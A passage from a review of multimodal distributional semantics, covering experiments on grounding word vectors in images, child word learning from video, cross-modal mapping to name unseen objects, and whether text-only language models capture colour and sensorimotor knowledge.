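The experiment did not compare the model with text-only vectors, and later work suggests that this omission matters. In *Images of the unseen*, Günther, Petilli and colleagues (2020) used 7,801 words to learn a linear mapping from text-only vectors to image vectors, then ran the same kind of picture-choice test on other words. In their largest experiment, with 371 words and more than 160 people, participants preferred the model's pictures to random ones even for the most abstract words, though the preference was stronger for concrete words. So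 a model can find fitting pictures for abstract words without learning text and images together. Many of the pictures for abstract words showed people, which the team had not expected.

It is also unclear how people do this test. *How direct is the link between words and images?* (Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues, 2022) suggests that they name the things in the two pictures and choose the picture whose name is more closely associated with the word. Someone given the word *childhood* and pictures of three children and a green plant can choose the children without a mental image of childhood. In Günther and colleagues' experiments, similarities between text-only vectors explained much of people's behaviour, and vectors with visual information did only modestly better in some cases. The 2015 test has the same design, so the objection applies to it too. The test shows that the model placed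 *freedom* near a suitable picture, but not that the picture is part of people's knowledge of the word.

Utsumi (2022), in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, tested indirect grounding, which represents an abstract word with pictures of related concrete words. For *evening*, the model used pictures of *dinner*, *candlelight* and *sunset*. Another model used pictures of the abstract word itself. A neural network then used the vectors to predict people's ratings of each word's meaning. For 116 abstract words, the average correlation was .772 with indirect pictures, .764 with direct pictures and .755 with text alone. The differences are significant but small, and words for emotions did not benefit. The results modestly support the idea that abstract words acquire some visual content through concrete ones, although text accounted for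 most of the models' accuracy.

The 2015 vectors also had a property that nobody had built into them. If abstract words go with more varied scenes, their visual information should be spread over more features. The team measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Each pᵢ is one entry's share of the vector's total, after all the entries have been made positive. For four entries with shares of .25 each, the entropy H is 2, the maximum. With shares of .97, .01, .01 and .01, it is 0.24. According to Baroni's slides, the entropy of version A's vectors had a correlation above .7 with abstractness across the words from Kiela and colleagues. Ordinary skip-gram vectors showed no such correlation, and version B's vectors showed one only after they were mapped into image space.

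So the pattern comes from the images, but perhaps not from the variety of scenes. In training, 69 of the concrete words had pictures, compared with two of the abstract ones, and direct training on pictures may have concentrated a vector's values in fewer entries. The assumption about variety is also less secure than it seems. *Unveiling the Mystery of Visual Attributes of Concrete and Abstract Concepts* (2024) reports that pictures of concrete things vary a great deal too, although they were still more consistent than pictures for abstract words when measured with a newer image network.

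### Learning from a mother's speech

In all these experiments, someone had already matched each picture to the right word, whereas a child has to work out which of the things in view a word refers to. Lazaridou, Chrupała and colleagues, again including Baroni, adapted the model to this problem in *Multimodal Semantic Learning from Child-Directed Input* (2016). They used transcripts of two videos, about ten minutes each, of a mother playing with a baby who could not yet talk. An earlier project had listed the toys and other objects in view during each utterance. They replaced each name on that list with an average image vector from 100 ImageNet pictures of the object.

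The resulting collection was tiny, with 624 utterances and 2,533 words. On average two objects were in view, and sometimes seven. Only a third of the utterances contained a word for any of them. In one utterance, the mother said "do i look pretty good with the hat on" while both a ring and a hat were visible.

The simplest version of the model pulls every word in an utterance towards every visible object. Over time, *hat* should move closest to the hat, because the two occur together more consistently than other combinations. A second version adds attention, which gives more weight to words that already fit an object:

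α(w, o) = exp(cos(w, o)) / Σᵣ exp(cos(r, o))

The sum covers all the words r in the utterance. If *hat* has a cosine of 0.8 with the hat and the other eight words in the mother's question have cosines of 0, *hat* gets a weight of .22 and each of the others gets .10. A third version also gives extra weight to objects that the mother is holding.

The team tested the models by ranking 17 objects for each of 37 words. The score combines precision and recall at the best cut-off for each word, and a perfect score is 1.

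| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Earlier models, with names for objects | .53 to .55 |
| Simplest version | .64 |
| With attention | .70 |
| With attention and held objects | .73 |
| Same, image vectors swapped between objects | .65 |
| Same, utterances in random order | .59 |

One earlier combination of models scored .83, but its developers had chosen its settings using the test data. Attention corrected some mistakes, such as matching *cow* with a pig. The order of the utterances mattered because an object such as a hat tends to stay in view while people talk about it.

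When the team swapped the image vectors among objects, each object still had a consistent vector, but the one for lamb no longer resembled the one for sheep. The model's score dropped to .65, which was still about .10 higher than the earlier models, so more than half of its lead came from something other than real visual information, probably the skip-gram method. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude from the drop that their improvement came largely from real visual information, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

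Eight words occurred only once, and the model matched seven of them with the right object. It matched the eighth, *kitty*, with a book. The model could also recognise new examples. For each of 19 words, the team used the model to rank 40 new pictures, a quarter of which showed the right kind of object, and on average 62% of the top ten were correct. Many of the mistakes were visually similar things, such as sheep for *lamb*, and young children overextend words in much the same way.

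The team called for larger recordings of what children see and hear, and these now exist. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours of video from head cameras worn by 48 children. Their models also learned by bringing words closer to the scenes in which they occurred. The best model picked the right picture for a word out of four 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

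That model, however, relied on an image network trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. Scores were far lower with networks trained only on the children's videos. The 2016 study also used an image network that had already been trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects. Both studies show that a learner can link words to objects once it can see well, but they don't explain how a child learns to see that well.

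Most of the speech in the videos did not help in learning what objects are called. An AI model classified only 10% of the video frames as matching what someone was saying, and training on these alone raised the score to 88.8%. Frank and colleagues also trained text-only vectors on the same speech. The best of these correlated at .45 with adults' ratings of how related pairs of nouns are, compared with .31 for the model that learned from the videos. But the video model's similarities still correlated with the ratings after the team controlled for the text-only ones, so even here the images added information missing from the words.

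## The 2016 survey, and whether text alone can be enough

*Grounding Distributional Semantics in the Visual World* (Baroni, 2016), a survey in the journal *Language and Linguistics Compass*, distinguishes two ways researchers had been connecting words and pictures. One is fusion, as in the 2014 model. The other, cross-modal mapping, keeps word and image vectors separate and learns to map one kind to the other.

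In *Multimodal and Cross-Modal Distributional Semantics*, the abstract of a 2014 talk, Baroni described two separate problems with text-only models, lack of grounding and lack of reference. Lack of grounding covers both the psychological objection to these models and the objection that they miss information. He called lack of reference "perhaps an even more serious problem", because a text-only theory cannot explain "how we can talk about things". He presented fusion as a response to the grounding problem and cross-modal mapping as a start on the reference problem.

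*Is this a wampimuk?* (Lazaridou, Bruni and Baroni, 2014) gives the example of an agent that has to decide whether the sentence *There is a dog in the room* is true. The agent can learn from a text-only model that dogs are related to cats, but not what to look for. Fusion would improve the comparison of *dog* with *cat*, but the agent also needs a way to match what it sees to the right word.

### Finding words for unfamiliar things

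The title comes from the sentence "We found a cute, hairy wampimuk sleeping behind the tree." Nobody has seen a wampimuk, but most readers will imagine a small animal. The team wanted a system that could use such clues in reverse, taking a picture of something unfamiliar and finding the word whose contexts fit it.

They made text and image vectors much as in the 2014 model, with the wide text window, and used SVD to compress each kind to 300 numbers. They then learned a mapping from image vectors to word vectors, using words that had both. The simplest of their four methods was linear regression:

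M = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀW

Each row of V is an image vector, and the same row of W is the vector of the matching word. M is the matrix that minimizes the squared error between V × M and W. To name a new picture with image vector v, the program computes v × M and finds the word vector that has the highest cosine with it. The best method replaced M with a small neural network, which can also capture non-linear relations.

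The team ran two zero-shot tests. One used tiny pictures, 32 pixels square, of 90 kinds of things. The mapping learned from 71 of them, including hamsters, mice and rabbits, and the test pictures showed the other 19, including squirrels. The other test used the ESP Game pictures and about 9,500 words, 30% of which the team kept for testing. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right word was among the first 1 or 10:

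| Test and method | First 1 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 words, guessing | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| 90 words, linear regression | 2.4 | 33.0 |
| 90 words, neural network | 3.9 | 37.9 |
| 9,500 words, guessing | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 9,500 words, neural network | 0.8 | 9.7 |

With 9,500 words to choose from, the network got the right word into its first ten almost a hundred times as often as guessing would, but it rarely put that word first. This is probably partly because the predicted vector for a new picture is a blend of the training words' vectors, which biases it towards those words. The mapping also tended to produce words that were on the right topic but named the wrong thing. For *bakery*, the nearest words were *quiche*, *bread*, *pie*, *bagel* and *curry*. For *tiger* they were *cat*, *microchip*, *kitten*, *vet* and *pet*, presumably because the mapping had placed the tiger near words used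 in texts about pet cats.

In these tests, the system had a word vector based on every occurrence of the word in the text collection. Children sometimes link a word to a thing after hearing it once, which psychologists call fast mapping. To imitate this, Lazaridou and colleagues took 34 concrete words and made their text vectors from only a few randomly chosen sentences. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among the 34 candidates, where guessing would give about 17:

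| Sentences per word | From picture to word | From word to picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| All available | 5.5 | 5.9 |

For mapping pictures to words, 20 sentences worked almost as well as the whole collection. They helped little in the other direction, perhaps because the mapping then starts from an unreliable vector made from a few sentences, rather than from a picture, which is reliable. The team considers going from picture to word more natural, since a learner often notices a new object and then listens for its name.

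However, the words were not really new to the system, because they were ordinary ones like *guitar* and *potato* and the team had computed the SVD compression from the complete text collection. The system also had vectors for thousands of other words, based on far more language than any child hears. The team planned further tests with invented words and with text closer to what children encounter.

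In his 2015 talk, Baroni extended the mapping from words to pictures under the heading "Imagining things you've never seen!" His example was a passage about the hyrax, an animal that looks a bit like a large guinea pig and has tiny tusks. The system makes a word vector from the text, maps it to a visual vector and generates a picture from that.

Cross-modal mapping comes closer to reference than fusion does, because it can connect a word with a kind of thing that nobody has labelled for the system. But it must first learn from thousands of other things that people have labelled. Glenberg and Robertson's objection, that someone has to know which pictures contain rabbits, still applies to those labels.

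### The objection that text is enough

Adding pictures to text would be pointless if the text already contained the same information. The psychologist Max Louwerse argued in 2011 that linguistic and perceptual information are strongly correlated, and Bruni and colleagues considered the objection in their 2014 paper. People talk about the world they perceive, so a child can also learn about it from sentences. If this argument is taken to its limit, vectors from text would be indistinguishable from vectors based on perception. Louwerse's position seems to have been milder, since Bruni and colleagues described it in 2011 as a convergence of symbolic and perceptual theories of meaning.

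The most striking evidence for the objection comes from people blind from birth. Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that they can have excellent knowledge of colour words, citing a 2007 study by Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill. So language can evidently convey a good deal about colour.

This does not make a text-only model a good model of a person. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, point out that blind people have other senses, such as touch, which provide information that correlates with visual knowledge. Studies of blind people have also often covered only a narrow range of words, such as colour terms. Their case also doesn't show that text alone is enough for reference, because a blind person can pick up the banana that someone is talking about.

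In their 2014 paper, Bruni and colleagues reply that text-only models do miss perceptual information. They cite four studies from 2008 to 2011, two of them led by Baroni, in which such models captured encyclopaedic facts and the uses of things but tended to miss concrete properties.

This is evidence only about the models of the time, and the text might still have contained the information. Baroni's own comparison of counting and predicting models gave some reason to suspect that it did, because the predicting models learned more from a similar amount of text.

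### Colour in text-only language models

Text-only models did poorly on colour in 2012. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether three larger models that had learned only from text, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, arrange colour words in the way people see colours.

They used 330 standard colour chips, which 51 people had named in their own words, and kept the 18 most common names. For each name, they averaged the colours of the chips that people had given it. They did this in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They turned each distance d into a similarity:

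similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

Two colours 10 units apart have a similarity of .90, and two colours 50 units apart have a similarity of .08.

For the language models, the team averaged each colour word's vectors over many sentences. In one version, all the colour words appeared in the same 366 sentences about things that come in many colours, such as *the skirt is red*. This kept familiar combinations like green grass from influencing the comparison directly. The team then ranked all pairs of colour words by similarity, once for the model and once for CIELAB, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation.

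The best layer of BERT scored .24 in this version, so the two rankings agreed about which of two pairs was more similar in roughly 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. When the team shuffled the colours, there was no significant agreement. Simpler methods also captured some of the structure. An older kind of word vector scored .23, and co-occurrence counts in a three-word window scored .17. Warm colours matched better than cool ones, and words that tend to occur in fixed combinations matched less well.

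In a further test, the team learned a linear mapping from word vectors to colours. The score was the share of variation in colour that the mapping explained, minus the share it explained with shuffled colours. It was .76 for BERT and .78 for ELECTRA, but the co-occurrence counts also scored between .70 and .72. The design probably made this test easy. The mapping had to predict the colours of new chips, and each chip's vector was the average of the vectors for its names. Neighbouring chips have similar names, so even arbitrary vectors for the 18 words might have worked fairly well.

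The similarity rankings are therefore the better evidence. They show that text contains some of the structure of colour, which weakens the claim that this information is missing. But a model could place *red* close to *orange* and still label crows white, so the rankings do not show that the models can match things to their colours, which was the task in 2012. The linear mapping, which bears on reference, depended on chips that people had already named.

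### Do images still help when there is a lot of text?

If text carries some perceptual information, pictures may add less to a model trained on enough text. Shahmohammadi and colleagues had improved ordinary word vectors with their mapping from captions, and they also tried it on BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence. BERT had already learned from more than three billion words. They added a layer trained to predict pictures from captions, then trained both the original and the extended model on eight language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

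The extended model's average score was about 1% higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gains appeared mainly on tasks with few training examples. On two tasks with about 400,000 examples each, the results were almost identical.

But when the team skipped this training and gave the vectors to a simple classifier, the average rose by 5%, with significant differences on most tasks. The team also trained ordinary word vectors from scratch on two small text collections, and the mapping consistently improved the vectors' agreement with people's ratings. Here too, some of the gain may come from the captions.

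These results support Baroni's psychological argument, since people learn their first language from much less text than BERT. They give less support to the claim that models need the information in images. Training on large amounts of text and on each task mostly made up for the lack of images. But the tasks seldom depended on what things look like, so they could not show everything a model misses without images.

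### Ratings of senses and movement

Xu and colleagues tested perceptual knowledge more directly. They took 4,442 words that people had rated in two large projects. In one, people rated qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

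The team gave almost the same instructions to four models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on text and images. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the team asked them how people experience each thing.

People also disagree with each other, so the team compared a model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The table counts the scales on which the model's agreement was not significantly lower:

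| Type of scale | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on senses and movement came from GPT-4. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was larger on scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine. How closely a scale correlated with vision explained 70% of the variation in that lead, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's lead over PaLM.

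Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help, though they acknowledge they could not separate the effect of images from other differences between the models. Some of their results suggest that general improvements in language models may explain much of GPT-4's success. GPT-4 also closed nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap with people on taste, which is almost uncorrelated with vision in people's ratings. Gemini also learned from images but did not reach the human level on any sense. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4.

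The ratings also leave out most of what Baroni's argument is about. A high score for sight records that people experience bananas by seeing them, but not that bananas are yellow. The study therefore shows a gap in these models' output about human experience, but not how much information the models contain about how particular things look.

Some of that gap may come from how models answer rather than what they have learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how strongly 2,358 English words relate to the senses and movement. They then tested it on a separate set of 1,572 words, checking whether words with similar ratings from the model also had similar ratings from people. The correlation rose from .19 to .72.

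Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to .58. Those ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement on movement also improved, from .11 to .35. Ratings of some words cannot by themselves reveal how people experience others, so the model must already have had much of the relevant information. Additional training in a question-and-answer format helped far less, which suggests the model also needed to learn how to give ratings.

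Before the additional training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight correlated at −.08 with people's, even though the model can process images. Learning from pictures evidently does not guarantee good answers about what people see.

The experiment also shows why such scores cannot settle the question of reference. The additional training used only words and numbers, but it brought the model's answers much closer to those of people who can see, smell and move. A model can therefore match human sensory ratings well without gaining any new connection to the things its words are supposed to be about.
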